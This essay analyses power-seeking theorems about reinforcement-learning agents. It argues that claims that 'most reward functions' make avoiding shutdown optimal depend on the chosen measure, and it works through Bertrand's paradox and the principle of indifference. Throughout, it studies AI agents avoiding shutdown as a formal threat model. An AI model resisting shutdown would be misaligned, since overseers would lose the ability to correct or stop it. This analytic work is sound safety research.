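# Uniform Distributions over Reward Functions and Their Dependence on Parametrization

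## What "most reward functions" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the system's environment. Several theorems about advanced AI agents state that "most reward functions" make a certain behaviour optimal, and the behaviour that has drawn the most attention is avoiding shutdown. Because there are infinitely many reward functions, "most" has a definite meaning only once someone chooses a way to measure sets of them. Probabilists have known since Joseph Bertrand's nineteenth-century puzzle about random chords of a circle that a measure that seems to treat the possibilities equally under one description can seem to favour some of them under another.

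The informal idea came before the theorems. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so that one could predict something about a very intelligent agent while knowing next to nothing about what it ultimately wants. His first example is self-preservation. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis and stated it for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", without trying to quantify how wide. (The thesis also runs from the claim that such means would help to the claim that agents will pursue them, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to that step: most people could use more money and still don't rob banks.)

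Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to formalize the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and that in many environments this includes avoiding shutdown.

### States, rewards and optimal policies

The setting is a finite Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. The environment stays fixed while the reward function varies. Because there are finitely many states, a reward function is a vector with one entry per state, and a set of reward functions is a region in a space with as many dimensions as there are states.

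A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value depends on a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which gives a reward *t* steps ahead the weight γ^*t*. The value is the sum, over all states, of the discounted number of visits to each state times the reward there. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, and every reward function has at least one optimal policy.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a simplified version of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him and the game ends. If he goes right, he survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. The example ignores the game's usual score. Any assignment of numbers to states counts as a reward function, including one that rates the game-over screen highest.

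Put one corridor state between the right turn and the fruit, and let the player stay forever in whichever ending he reaches. Going left then earns γ/(1−γ) times the ghost ending's reward. Going right earns γ times the corridor's reward plus γ²/(1−γ) times the better of the two fruit rewards. Multiply both by (1−γ)/γ and left comes out strictly better exactly when

$$R(\text{ghost}) > (1-\gamma)\,R(\text{corridor}) + \gamma\,\max\{R(\text{cherry}), R(\text{apple})\}.$$

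A very impatient agent (γ near 0) compares the reward of the ghost with that of the corridor, while a very patient one compares the end states and gives the corridor little weight. Turner and colleagues' shutdown result concerns the patient extreme, where the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. The problem then reduces to one shutdown state, *n* surviving end states, and an agent that picks whichever state has the highest reward. In the Pac-Man example, *n* = 2.

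### The probability that shutdown is optimal

The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the ghost, the cherry and the apple in six ways. Shutdown is optimal in two of the six, or a third, because the ghost gets the 10 in those two.

The same third appears if chance supplies the numbers too. Suppose each state gets its reward by an independent draw from one common continuous distribution (the standard abbreviation is i.i.d., "independent and identically distributed"). Ties then have probability zero, and since nothing distinguishes one state from another, all (*n*+1)! rankings of the end states are equally likely. The shutdown state comes top in *n*! of them. Hence

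$$P(\text{shutdown is optimal}) = \frac{n!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The probability that shutdown has the highest reward is 1/3 for Pac-Man and 1/100 for an agent with 99 ways of surviving. For rewards uniform between 0 and 1, this probability can also be calculated by integration. If the shutdown state has reward *x*, each of the other *n* states has a lower reward with probability *x*, and all of them do with probability *x*^*n*. Integrating *x*^*n* from 0 to 1 gives 1/(*n*+1).

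Turner and colleagues call this kind of quantity an optimality probability, meaning the probability, under a stated distribution over reward functions, that some optimal policy takes a given action. "Some" matters when ties are possible. If a separate fair coin flip decides whether each of the three endings is worth 0 or 1, shutdown is among the best endings with probability 5/8 and survival with probability 7/8. These add up to more than 1 because the two tie half the time. The 1/(*n*+1) result depends on the continuity assumption.

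The result also requires a patient agent. When all four rewards in the corridor version are uniform between 0 and 1, the inequality above gives going left an optimality probability of 1/2 − γ/6. Death is therefore about as likely to be optimal as not when γ is close to 0, and the probability that it is optimal falls to 1/3 only as γ approaches 1.

Having more options also does not always raise an action's optimality probability. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where going north keeps three places to settle within reach and going northeast keeps only two of those three. Under uniform i.i.d. reward, northeast is still optimal with probability 2/3 and north with probability 1/3, because north is a detour for any agent whose favourite place is one of the two that northeast keeps within reach. Their theorem about average reward concerns where agents end up, and inferring their next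 action from it requires further assumptions about the route.

All of these figures depend on the distribution over reward functions. If one is certain that the ghost ending is worth 1 and everything else 0, the optimality probability of dying is 1, not 1/3. Turner and colleagues note that what optimal policies "tend" to do seems to depend on one's prior beliefs. To address this, they defined "most" by comparing each reward function with its own permutations, as in the six ways of assigning 10, 5 and 0.

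### Why an infinite set needs a measure

Counting the reward functions of each sort can't replace a distribution over them, because counting doesn't give a useful comparison between infinite sets. ThatsMaths' *The Size of Things* (2021) gives the standard illustration, two concentric circles of different sizes. Every radius of the large circle meets each circle at one point. This pairs off their points with none left over, so the small circle has as many points as the large one.

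The same is true of reward functions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward functions of the Pac-Man example fill a cube with one axis per ending. Those that make shutdown optimal form a pyramid inside it, whose base is the face where the ghost's reward equals 1 and whose tip is the corner where all three rewards are 0. The pyramid has a third of the cube's volume, which is the same 1/3 as before. But its points can be paired off with those in the rest of the cube, just like the points of the two circles, so the reward functions that favor survival take up more volume but are not more numerous.

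Volume is an example of a measure, a rule that assigns sets nonnegative sizes that add when non-overlapping sets are combined. A probability distribution is a measure whose total is 1. In a continuous space, one usually describes it by a density, the probability per unit of volume around each point. A uniform distribution has the same density everywhere.

Saying that every reward function is equally likely does not define a uniform distribution. Norton makes this point in *Problems for Probability* with the colours of the spectrum. Each single wavelength must get probability zero, and those zeros do not determine the probability of a band of colours. Very uneven distributions can also give every single point probability zero. For instance, if the cherry's and the apple's rewards stay uniform but the ghost's reward *x* has density 3*x*², which gives more weight to high values, each individual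 reward function still has probability zero. The optimality probability of shutdown is now the integral of 3*x*² · *x*², or 3/5, so by this measure most reward functions favour dying.

The usual justification for the flat density is the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities should get equal probability if one has no reason to discriminate between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) traces it to the classical theory of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who defined probability as the share of favourable cases among "equally possible" ones. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921 and, as Norton notes, warned immediately after stating it that it can lead to contradictions.

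The principle of indifference assigns a probability of one third to each of three endings about which we know nothing. For a continuum of reward vectors, it needs a measure to define which regions are equal before it can assign them equal probability. Turner and colleagues point out that independent uniform rewards give the maximum-entropy distribution, roughly the one that builds in the least information. The encyclopedia counts maximum entropy as a generalization of indifference, so this argument also appeals to indifference.

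Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes weaker assumptions about the distribution. He reads "most final goals" as a claim about an agent with randomly generated goals, where the randomness expresses our ignorance. Among other things, he requires the distribution to be symmetric (swapping the values of two outcomes never changes the probability) and to give positive probability to every region with positive volume. Symmetry alone is enough for the 1/3 if ties have probability zero. But many distributions meet both conditions, and they give different answers to any question that depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

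### Credence, production and counting

People use a distribution over reward functions for quite different jobs, and the arithmetic looks the same in all of them.

The distribution may represent a person's credence, or degree of confidence. Turner and colleagues introduce their distributions as the prior beliefs of someone who knows the environment but not the exact reward, or who is reasoning about future agents whose details nobody knows yet. The ignorance Tarsney describes also fits this reading. Credences should depend on evidence, so two people with different evidence can reasonably hold different ones.

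It may instead describe how agents are produced. If developers and their training methods produce agents with different reward functions at different rates, those rates are facts about the world even if no one has measured them. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some permutations are more likely to be specified than others. Turner and Tadepalli also acknowledge in a footnote that "reward function" only loosely describes a trained agent's goals. If so, it isn't obvious what the rates would be rates of.

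It may also be only a measure of what share of a set has some property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that normalized length, area and volume all satisfy the axioms of probability, though nobody seriously offers them as interpretations of probability. The pyramid's share of the cube, one third, is a quantity of this kind.

The three numbers can easily differ. If there are nine surviving end states, shutdown is optimal on a tenth of the volume. A laboratory might deliberately give the shutdown state the highest reward in half the agents it builds, and an outsider who has heard of this policy and half believes it might put the chance that shutdown is optimal for the next agent at 0.3. None of these figures is a mistake. A theorem can establish the tenth, but deriving the outsider's credence from it requires an extra premise, usually indifference, and deriving the laboratory's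 rate requires information about the laboratory.

Norton's spectrum example shows the difficulty with relying on indifference. Someone indifferent over wavelength gives the band from 400 to 500 nanometres the same probability as the band from 600 to 700. But in terms of frequency, the first band is about 150 terahertz wide and the second about 70, so someone indifferent over frequency gives the first more than twice the probability of the second, even though the light is the same. Rewards can also be described in different ways. The density 3*x*², which made shutdown the favourite, is flat if the ghost's reward is recorded as its cube. That would be an odd way to record it, but the word "uniform" does not rule it out. Which conclusions about "most reward functions", then, stay the same when the description of the reward functions changes?

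## Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle about random chords in 1889. The principle of indifference seems to give at least three answers to it.

### Three ways to draw a chord

Bertrand's paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. A chord is a straight line between two points of the circle. If the circle has radius 1, each side of the triangle has length √3. A chord whose midpoint is at distance *d* from the centre has length 2√(1 − *d*²), which is more than √3 exactly when *d* is less than 1/2.

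Bertrand's endpoint method fixes one end of the chord and places a corner of the triangle there. The chord can make any angle between 0 and 180 degrees with the tangent at that point. It is longer than the triangle's side if it passes through the triangle, which happens when the angle is between 60 and 120 degrees. If the angle is uniformly distributed, the probability that the chord is longer than the side is 1/3.

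The radius method fixes the direction of the chord and slides the chord along the radius perpendicular to it. If the chord's distance *d* from the centre is uniform between 0 and 1, *d* is less than 1/2 with probability 1/2.

In the midpoint method, one picks a point inside the circle and draws the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The long chords have their midpoints in an inner disc of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. If the point is uniform over the disc, the probability is 1/4. (The centre is a nuisance here, because it is the midpoint of every diameter. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, therefore leaves diameters out of the problem. They have probability zero under all three methods, so the answers stay the same.)

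### The cube factory and the change-of-variables formula

Van Fraassen's chapter *Indifference* (1989) gives a simpler example with the same structure. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres, and we know nothing else about it. If the largest possible edge is the unit of length, the edge *s* lies between 0 and 1. What is the probability that *s* is at most 1/2?

If a cube's edge length is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability that it is at most 1/2 is 1/2. The area of a face also lies between 0 and 1, and it is at most 1/4 exactly when the edge is at most 1/2, so a uniform distribution over area gives the same event a probability of 1/4. The volume is at most 1/8 in those same cases, so a uniform distribution over volume gives a probability of 1/8.

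The rule for converting a density from one variable to another explains the disagreement. Let *X* have density *f*<sub>X</sub>, and let *Y* = *g*(*X*), where *g* is smooth and either always increasing or always decreasing. A short interval of *Y* and the matching interval of *X* contain the same cubes, so they must have the same probability. Their widths differ, however, so the densities must differ too:

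$$f_Y(y) = f_X\big(g^{-1}(y)\big)\,\left|\frac{d}{dy}\,g^{-1}(y)\right|.$$

If the edge length *s* is uniform and the volume is *v* = *s*³, this gives the volume the density (1/3)*v*^(−2/3), which is high near zero. Integrating that density from 0 to 1/8 gives 1/2, the same answer as before. The contradiction appears only if someone applies the principle of indifference again, to the volume, and replaces the converted density with a flat one.

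Conversely, if the volume is uniform, the edge has density 3*s*², and half of all cubes have an edge above 0.79. The same density made the ghost ending the likely favourite in the Pac-Man example. A uniform density stays uniform only if the derivative in the formula is constant, which means that *g* only rescales and shifts. Switching from centimetres to inches therefore keeps the density uniform, unlike switching from edges to volumes.

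The formula also puts Bertrand's three methods on one scale, by giving the density of *d* that each of them implies.

| What is uniform | Density of *d* between 0 and 1 | Probability of a long chord |
|---|---|---|
| Angle at a fixed endpoint | 2 / (π√(1 − *d*²)) | 1/3 |
| Distance from the centre | 1 | 1/2 |
| Midpoint over the disc | 2*d* | 1/4 |

Scientists had relied on such distributions long before Bertrand. Van Fraassen recounts how Daniel Bernoulli argued in the 1730s that the planets' orbits could not have lined up by chance. All six known planets moved within 7.5 degrees of the Sun's equator, out of a possible 90, and Bernoulli took the probability to be (1/12)⁶, or about 3 in 10 million. He assumed that the angle of inclination was uniform. One could just as well assume that the axis of each orbit is equally likely to point in any direction in space. The chance of an inclination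 below 7.5 degrees is then 1 − cos 7.5°, or about 0.0086 instead of 0.083, and the probability for all six planets falls to about 4 in 10 trillion. Switching between these two assumptions changes the probability by a factor of almost a million but not the conclusion, since anyone who found Bernoulli's argument convincing with one number would find it convincing with the other.

### Grouping a finite number of possibilities

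The difficulty also arises with finitely many outcomes. A die either shows a 2 or it doesn't, and indifference between those two possibilities gives the 2 a probability of 1/2. Indifference between the six faces gives it 1/6. A forum post titled *What makes a probability question well defined part ii* settles this case by symmetry. Our information does not distinguish between the faces, so we must give each the same probability. That probability cannot be 1/2, because the six probabilities would then add up to more than 1.

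The principle of indifference works for a die because its six faces are interchangeable. If a stranger is a native of either France or Great Britain, applying indifference to the two countries gives France a probability of 1/2, but listing England, Scotland and Wales separately lowers it to 1/4. We have nothing like the die's shape to determine which list contains the interchangeable items. If we divide an event into *a* possibilities and its opposite into *b*, indifference gives the event a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*), which can be any fraction between 0 and 1 depending on our choice of *a* and *b*. Philosophers call this the partition problem.

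The cube factory is a continuous version of the same problem. If the possible edge lengths are divided into eight equal intervals, four contain cubes with an edge of at most 1/2, but if the possible volumes are divided into eight equal intervals, only one does. The choice of variable determines which intervals count as equal. With a finite list, one can at least hope that there is a finest division. The finest division of a continuum is into single points, and each of those has probability zero, as with the wavelengths of light.

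### Several problems, or one problem with a right answer

Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that there are exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox. The distinction strategy is to treat Bertrand's question as several different problems, each with its own answer. The well-posing strategy is to look for a reading that gives a single problem with a single right answer. Marinoff (1994), in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, follows the distinction strategy, arguing that the original question is vague and that the paradox disappears once the variations are stated clearly.

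The distinction strategy is appealing because picking midpoints and picking angles are different procedures, so there is no obvious reason they should give the same result. Van Fraassen replies that the strategy abandons the principle of indifference, which was supposed to turn an incompletely described situation into a definite probability. If the question must first specify which variable is uniform, the principle adds nothing. Shackel also rejects the strategy, both in Marinoff's version and in general. Van Fraassen's reply seems right about the principle, but it doesn't affect someone who only wants to know how often a particular machine produces long chords.

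For the cube factory, the well-posing strategy suggests a log-uniform measure. Length, area and volume are all positive quantities, and the unit of measurement should not matter. Up to an overall factor, only one measure on the positive numbers stays the same when everything is multiplied by a constant, and it gives the interval from *a* to *b* the size log *b* − log *a*. If the edge lies between 1 and 3, the probability that it is at most 2 is log 2 / log 3, or 0.631. In terms of area, a face lies between 1 and 9, and the probability that it is at most 4 is log 4 / log 9. This is also 0.631, because squaring a quantity doubles its logarithm and the factor of two cancels. The log-uniform measure requires a smallest edge above zero, since it gives any interval that reaches down to zero an infinite size.

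Van Fraassen, following Peter Milne, then applies the same measure to a mixture of wine and water. A glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of the mixture, with at least 1 of each liquid. The probability that at least half is water is 0.267 if the share of water is log-uniform between 0.1 and 0.9, but 0.5 if the ratio of wine to water is log-uniform between 1/9 and 9. The answers differ because converting the share to the ratio involves subtraction as well as division, and taking logarithms doesn't simplify subtraction. Flat densities also disagree, giving 0.5 for the share and 0.1 for the ratio. The log-uniform measure can't be adjusted to remove the disagreement, because indifference to units fully determines it.

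Maximum entropy, which Turner and colleagues mention in support of independent uniform rewards, has the same problem. The entropy of a density *f* is the integral of −*f* log *f*, and on a bounded range with no further constraints, the flat density maximizes it, whichever variable is used. Maximizing the entropy of the edge therefore gives a uniform edge, while maximizing that of the volume gives a uniform volume. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, conclude that the maximum entropy principle is no better at solving the chord problem than the principle of indifference, and that it leads to a further chord paradox.

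### Jaynes's invariance argument

The physicist Edwin Jaynes made the best-known attempt to find one right answer to the chord problem. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he proposed applying indifference to transformations of the problem instead of to its outcomes. Bertrand does not say how large the circle is, where it lies or which way the observer is facing, so a solution should stay the same when any of these change. Drory goes through the derivation step by step.

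Jaynes imagines someone throwing long straws onto a floor with a circle on it, and describes each chord by its midpoint. Invariance under rotation means the probability can depend only on the distance *r* from the centre. Let *F*(*r*) be the probability that the midpoint lies within *r* of the centre of a circle of radius 1.

For scale, draw a smaller circle of radius *a* around the same centre. A straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one and has the same midpoint in both. If size is irrelevant, the midpoints inside the small circle must have the same distribution, relative to its radius, as the midpoints in the large one. This means that *F*(*ar*)/*F*(*a*) = *F*(*r*), and the continuous solutions are powers:

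$$F(r) = r^{q}, \qquad P(\text{long chord}) = F(1/2) = 2^{-q}.$$

The radius method has *q* = 1 and the midpoint method has *q* = 2. This step rules out the endpoint method. A third of its chords in the large circle are long, but of all its chords that also cross a circle half the size, about 48 percent are long relative to that smaller circle.

Moving the circle settles the value of *q*. If the circle shifts by a distance *b*, a straw at distance *r* from the old centre, in direction θ, is at distance |*r* − *b* cos θ| from the new one. The straws have density proportional to *r*^(*q*−1) in distance and direction, and for this to look the same from both centres,

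$$r^{\,q-1} = |r - b\cos\theta|^{\,q-1}$$

must hold for every shift, so *q* = 1. With *q* = 2, straws would pass close to the centre of the circle less often than close to other points, and one could find out where the circle was by looking only at the straws. The answer is therefore 1/2. Jaynes threw straws at a circle on the floor, and the chords he got fitted the prediction. He also claimed that an invariant distribution is by far the most likely to turn up in experiments, because producing it takes the least skill.

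### The same symmetries with other answers

Drory argues that Jaynes's equations already describe straw-throwing, so the experiment does not confirm an independent analysis. In Drory's view, someone who had imagined a different procedure would have expressed the same three symmetries in different equations.

He first replaces the straws with darts. A dart hits the floor, and a straw attached to it turns until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If the circle moves, the dart stays in place and the chord changes, whereas with a thrown straw the line stays in place and the midpoint changes. Translation invariance now requires the probability per unit area to be the same at every point, which gives *q* = 2 and a probability of 1/4.

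In the procedure that gives 1/3, the experimenter stands at the centre of the circle, spins a needle, walks in the direction it points until he reaches the circle, and spins again to get the direction of the chord. Two angles describe the result, and they do not depend on the circle's size. They do not depend on its position either, because the procedure starts at its centre. The experimenter must still choose a direction from which to measure each angle. If neither choice affects the probabilities, every pair of angles must have the same density, and the probability of a long chord is 1/3.

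Drory also balanced a thin pointed stick upright at a random point on a paper circle and let it fall. In 700 attempts it fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were long, or 33.9 percent. This is about six standard errors below 1/2, the probability for thrown straws. The stick fell across the circle in 51.8 percent of attempts, and chance easily explains the difference from half. There is therefore no clear sign that he tilted the stick towards the circle, which would have produced too many long chords.

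The spinner meets the translation requirement because an experimenter who always walks to the centre first will get the same results wherever the circle is. A defender of Jaynes could say that this is too easy, but Drory argues that Bertrand's question requires no more, since it doesn't mention the circle's position. To get 1/2, one must also assume that the lines fall on the floor without regard to the circle, which is a fact about throwing straws. That seems enough to defeat the claim that the wording of the question has a unique solution. Jaynes's calculation still holds for straws, and Drory himself recommends the method for finding the right distribution once the procedure is known.

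### Averaging over all ways of choosing

If we do not know how someone selects the chord, we could try being indifferent about that too, which Shackel calls metaindifference. He argues that this leads to a regress, because averaging over the possible distributions requires a distribution over them, and choosing it raises the original problem again.

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, defend a version of the idea. They separate the "easy" problem of saying what sort of object is being tossed from the "hard" problem of saying what "at random" means once the object is known. For a stick, they record its signed distance across the circle as a number *x* between 0 and 2, so that the chord is long when *x* lies between 1/2 and 3/2. They divide this range into *n* cells of equal length and consider all 2^*n* − 1 ways of tossing that spread the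 probability evenly over some of the cells and never hit the others. With two cells, the stick can always land in the left half, always land in the right half, or land in either half with equal probability. Averaging over all these ways of tossing gives each cell the same probability, however large *n* is, so a long chord has probability 1/2. Similar averages give 1/3 for two pebbles thrown onto the circle and 1/4 for one pebble that marks the midpoint. If someone first picks one of these three procedures at random, the probability is 13/36.

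The answer depends entirely on which cells are made equal. Suppose one describes the stick by the angle whose sine is *x* − 1, and divides the range of angles (from −90 to 90 degrees) into equal cells. The chord is long for angles between −30 and 30 degrees, so the same averaging gives 1/3. In a 2024 book with the same title as his paper, Shackel makes the general objection that different ways of naming the chords give different averages.

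Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, replies to the book. He shows that the average does not depend on the particular family of distributions or on how one weights them. Any distribution over ways of tossing that stays the same when one cuts the range into equal cells and shuffles them has the uniform distribution as its average. This answers the worry about a regress, since all the admissible second-level distributions agree on the probabilities they produce. (There is a catch. Unless some of the ways of tossing give positive probability to single points, the only admissible choice is to be certain of the uniform distribution from the start.)

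He concedes the objection about naming, however, and proves a version of it. Suppose that a probability distribution on the range from 0 to 2 stayed the same under every rearrangement of its parts, including those that stretch some parts and compress others. It would have to be uniform, because swapping cells of equal length would leave it unchanged. But another rearrangement compresses the left half into the interval from 0 to 1/2 and stretches the right half over the rest. That interval would then have probability 1/2, while a uniform distribution gives it 1/4, so no such distribution exists. Indifference cannot determine how to measure size, whether one applies it to chords or to ways of choosing them.

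Sassoli de Bianchi instead takes the notion of size from the object. Only one measure on the straight lines in a plane, up to a constant factor, is unchanged by translations and rotations, and it gives Jaynes's 1/2. He also distinguishes between renaming the chords, which leaves every probability unchanged if the density is converted correctly, and declaring the new variable uniform, which describes a different experiment. His position is sensible, and close to what van Fraassen said about the distinction strategy, since the modeller has to supply the geometry before applying the principle of indifference.

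### Every answer from 0 to 1

The principle of indifference may be too strong. In *The Principles of Probability*, Swanson (2024) replaces the informal principle with a weaker, precise rule in a formal system of logic. Roughly, if swapping some of the names in a problem leaves all its assumptions unchanged, the swap must also leave the probabilities unchanged.

Applied to the chord, this rule requires only that the distribution of the midpoint be the same in every direction from the centre. It does not constrain the midpoint's distance from the centre. For any number *p* from 0 to 1, spreading probability *p* evenly over the inner disc and the remaining 1 − *p* evenly over the ring around it satisfies the rule and gives a long chord probability *p*. The rule is therefore consistent with every possible answer, including Bertrand's three.

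Swanson's weaker principle avoids the contradictory answers of the classical one by leaving questions open, though a defender of the classical principle might object that it no longer decides anything. The weaker principle also still depends partly on how a problem is described. If all we know about a number *c* is that it lies between 0 and 1, the principle places no constraint on it. If we also name the number 1 − *c*, the distribution of *c* must be symmetric around 1/2. If we instead name the number obtained from *c* by a function that swaps the interval from 0 to 1/3 with the interval from 1/3 to 1, *c* must have a probability of 1/2 of being at most 1/3. Swanson explains that adding a name changes the problem, because we no longer know which of the two numbers was the original.

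### What would single out a measure

The principle of indifference sometimes gives correct predictions. In Buffon's needle problem, someone drops a needle onto a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. Treating the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line as uniform and independent gives a probability of 1/π (about 0.318) that it crosses a line, and experiments agree closely. Replacing the angle with the separation of the needle's ends, measured perpendicular to the lines, and treating that as uniform gives 1/4. Van Fraassen shows that symmetry can rule this out, because rotating the lines leaves a uniform angle uniform but changes the distribution of the separation. Still, the prediction is correct because people who drop needles don't favour a direction. Someone who laid each needle parallel to the lines would almost never get a crossing, and we can't infer from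 ignorance that nobody does this.

Knowing the process that generates a quantity can tell us which distribution to use. Norton points out that the probabilities of dice are unambiguous because we make the dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. Knowing how the cube factory makes its cubes would resolve that puzzle too. If a worker sets the width of a cutter by spinning a dial, the edge length may well be uniformly distributed, and if a valve releases a random amount of molten iron into an adjustable mould, the volume may be. Without such knowledge, we need a symmetry that only one measure satisfies and a reason to think that the case at hand has that symmetry.

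For reward functions, the process would be whatever produces the agents, and the obvious symmetry is relabelling the states. This symmetry gives the 1/(*n*+1) result for shutdown, but it does not determine a single measure. Every continuous i.i.d. distribution has it, whether uniform in the reward, its cube or its logarithm.

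## Changing the scale on which reward is measured

We can build any continuous i.i.d. distribution over reward functions from the uniform one. For each state, we draw a number *u* independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then set the reward to *g*(*u*), where *g* is an increasing function shared by all states. For instance, if *g* is the cube root, the cube of the reward is uniform. Choosing a different i.i.d. distribution therefore amounts to choosing a different scale for reward.

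Applying an increasing function to rewards never changes which of two states has the higher reward, but it can change how the gaps between rewards compare. For example, if three states have rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the middle state is closer to the worst than to the best, but after taking logarithms it is closer to the best. The ranking is called ordinal information, and the relative size of the gaps is called cardinal information. The only increasing functions that preserve both are those that multiply every reward by the same positive number and add the same constant.

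### What the ranking settles

In the shutdown example only the ranking matters. The state with the highest *u* also has the highest *g*(*u*), so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/(*n*+1) on every scale. (Correlated rewards raise a further question, about what counts as a state.)

This strong result answers one version of the worry about Bertrand's paradox. Someone who assumes that the logarithm of reward is uniform will agree about shutdown with someone who assumes that its cube is. But they agree only because the agent can settle in a single state and stay there. Most of what agents do yields a sequence of different rewards or an uncertain reward, so the agent has to add rewards up or average them.

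### Staying in one state or alternating between two

Suppose one action leads to a state *A*, where the agent stays forever. The other leads to two states, *B* and *C*, which it must visit alternately. A patient agent compares the reward of *A* with the average reward of *B* and *C*. Writing *a*, *b* and *c* for the uniform numbers behind the three rewards, staying is better exactly when

$$g(a) > \frac{g(b)+g(c)}{2}.$$

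With rewards of 0.5 for *A* and 0.2 and 0.9 for the other two, alternating is better than staying because its average reward is 0.55. If the rewards are the logarithms of these numbers, staying is better, because the logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.69 and the other two average about −0.86. Taking logarithms changes the agent's objective, since the agent now adds up the logarithms instead of the original numbers.

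Applying the inverse of *g* to both sides shows that staying is better when *a* exceeds *m*, a kind of average of *b* and *c*. Since *a* is uniform, it exceeds *m* with probability 1 − *m*, so the probability that staying is better is 1 minus the expected value of *m*.

If reward is *u* itself, *m* is the ordinary average of *b* and *c*. Its expected value is 1/2, so staying is better with probability 1/2. If reward is log *u*, *m* is the geometric mean √(*bc*). The expected value of √*u* is 2/3, so by independence the expected value of *m* is (2/3)² = 4/9, and staying is better with probability 5/9. If reward is −log(1 − *u*), the same calculation applies to 1 − *b* and 1 − *c* with the inequality reversed, so staying is better with probability 4/9.

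| Reward | Staying is better with probability |
|---|---|
| *u*² | 0.459 |
| −log(1 − *u*) | 4/9 ≈ 0.444 |
| *u* | 1/2 |
| log *u* | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 |
| −1/*u* | 0.591 |

So "most reward functions favour staying" is true on two of these scales and false on two others, while the uniform scale gives an exact tie. Relabelling the states changes none of these distributions, so the symmetry that settled the shutdown example gives no reason to prefer one row over another.

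The ranking does still limit how far the answer can move. If *A* has the highest reward of the three, staying is better on any scale, since the average of two lower numbers is lower. If *A* has the lowest reward, alternating is better on any scale. Each of these happens with probability 1/3. Only when *A* ranks in the middle does the scale matter, and then staying is better if *A* is closer to the best state than to the worst. If *q* is the probability of this, given that *A* is in the middle,

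$$P(\text{staying is better}) = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{q}{3},$$

which lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The values of *q* for *u*, log *u* and −log(1 − *u*) are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3. Logarithms stretch the gaps at the bottom of the scale, so the worst state tends to be far away from the other two and drags the average down. The scale −log(1 − *u*) stretches the gaps at the top, and a very good state then pulls the average up.

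The probability that staying is the best choice can be brought arbitrarily close to either bound by changing the reward scale. With reward *u*^*k* and a large *k*, the best of the three states is usually worth far more than the other two combined, so staying is rarely the best choice from the middle-ranked state and the probability approaches 1/3. With 1 − (1 − *u*)^*k* and a large *k*, the worst state is usually the only noticeably bad one, and the probability approaches 2/3. No single scale reaches a bound exactly, because the middle-ranked state is sometimes nearly equal in reward to the best or worst state.

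The range widens if the agent has to cycle through more states. With *m* states in the cycle, the single state ranks first with probability 1/(*m*+1) and last with the same probability, so the probability that staying is better lies between 1/(*m*+1) and *m*/(*m*+1). For nine states, these bounds are 0.1 and 0.9, and staying is better with probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or 0.613, on the scale log *u* and with probability 0.387 on the scale −log(1 − *u*).

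Let *A* be the shutdown state, and suppose that a robot can survive only by going back and forth between its workplace and its charger. The surviving robot visits two states and the deactivated one visits one, yet the probability that shutdown is optimal can be anywhere between a third and two thirds, depending on the scale of reward. The theorem about average reward in Turner and colleagues does not cover this case. It requires the long-run behaviours available after one choice to include a relabelled copy of those available after the other, and no relabelling turns one state into an even mixture of two.

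### Impatient agents

The Pac-Man corridor is another case where the scale matters, because an impatient agent weighs the corridor's reward against the fruit's. Under uniform rewards, dying was optimal with probability 1/2 − γ/6. The corresponding formulas for the two logarithmic scales are

$$\frac{2-\gamma^2}{4-\gamma^2}\ \ \text{for } \log u, \qquad \frac{2}{(1+\gamma)(4-\gamma^2)}\ \ \text{for } -\log(1-u).$$

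All three give 1/2 as γ approaches 0 and 1/3 as it approaches 1, because at those extremes the agent compares single states and the ranking of their rewards is enough to determine the probability. They differ in between. At γ = 1/2, dying is optimal with probability 0.417 under uniform reward, 0.467 under log *u* and 0.356 under −log(1 − *u*). The ranking alone implies only that the probability lies between 1/4 (the probability that the ghost ending beats everything else) and 7/12.

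For the three distributions, the scale changes the size of the tendency to survive but not its direction. But because 7/12 is more than half, some scales would make dying optimal for most reward functions at this discount rate. This would require the worst state on an agent's path to outweigh all the others.

### Which scale is the right one?

A natural reply is that reward already has a scale. If an agent maximizes its total or expected reward, its choices reflect the gaps between rewards. For example, if it is indifferent between staying in a middling state and alternating between a good and a bad one, it values the middling state exactly halfway between them. This is a fact about the agent, so we can't freely replace its rewards with their logarithms.

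That seems right, but it only helps once we have a particular agent. We want to know how often, among agents of unknown type, the middling state would lie above the halfway point. Uniform reward answers this by assuming that, given the best and worst rewards, the middle one is equally likely to be anywhere between them. Knowing only that the three states are interchangeable doesn't justify that assumption. To get it from the principle of indifference, we would have to choose which variable is uniform, which is how the cube factory got its three answers.

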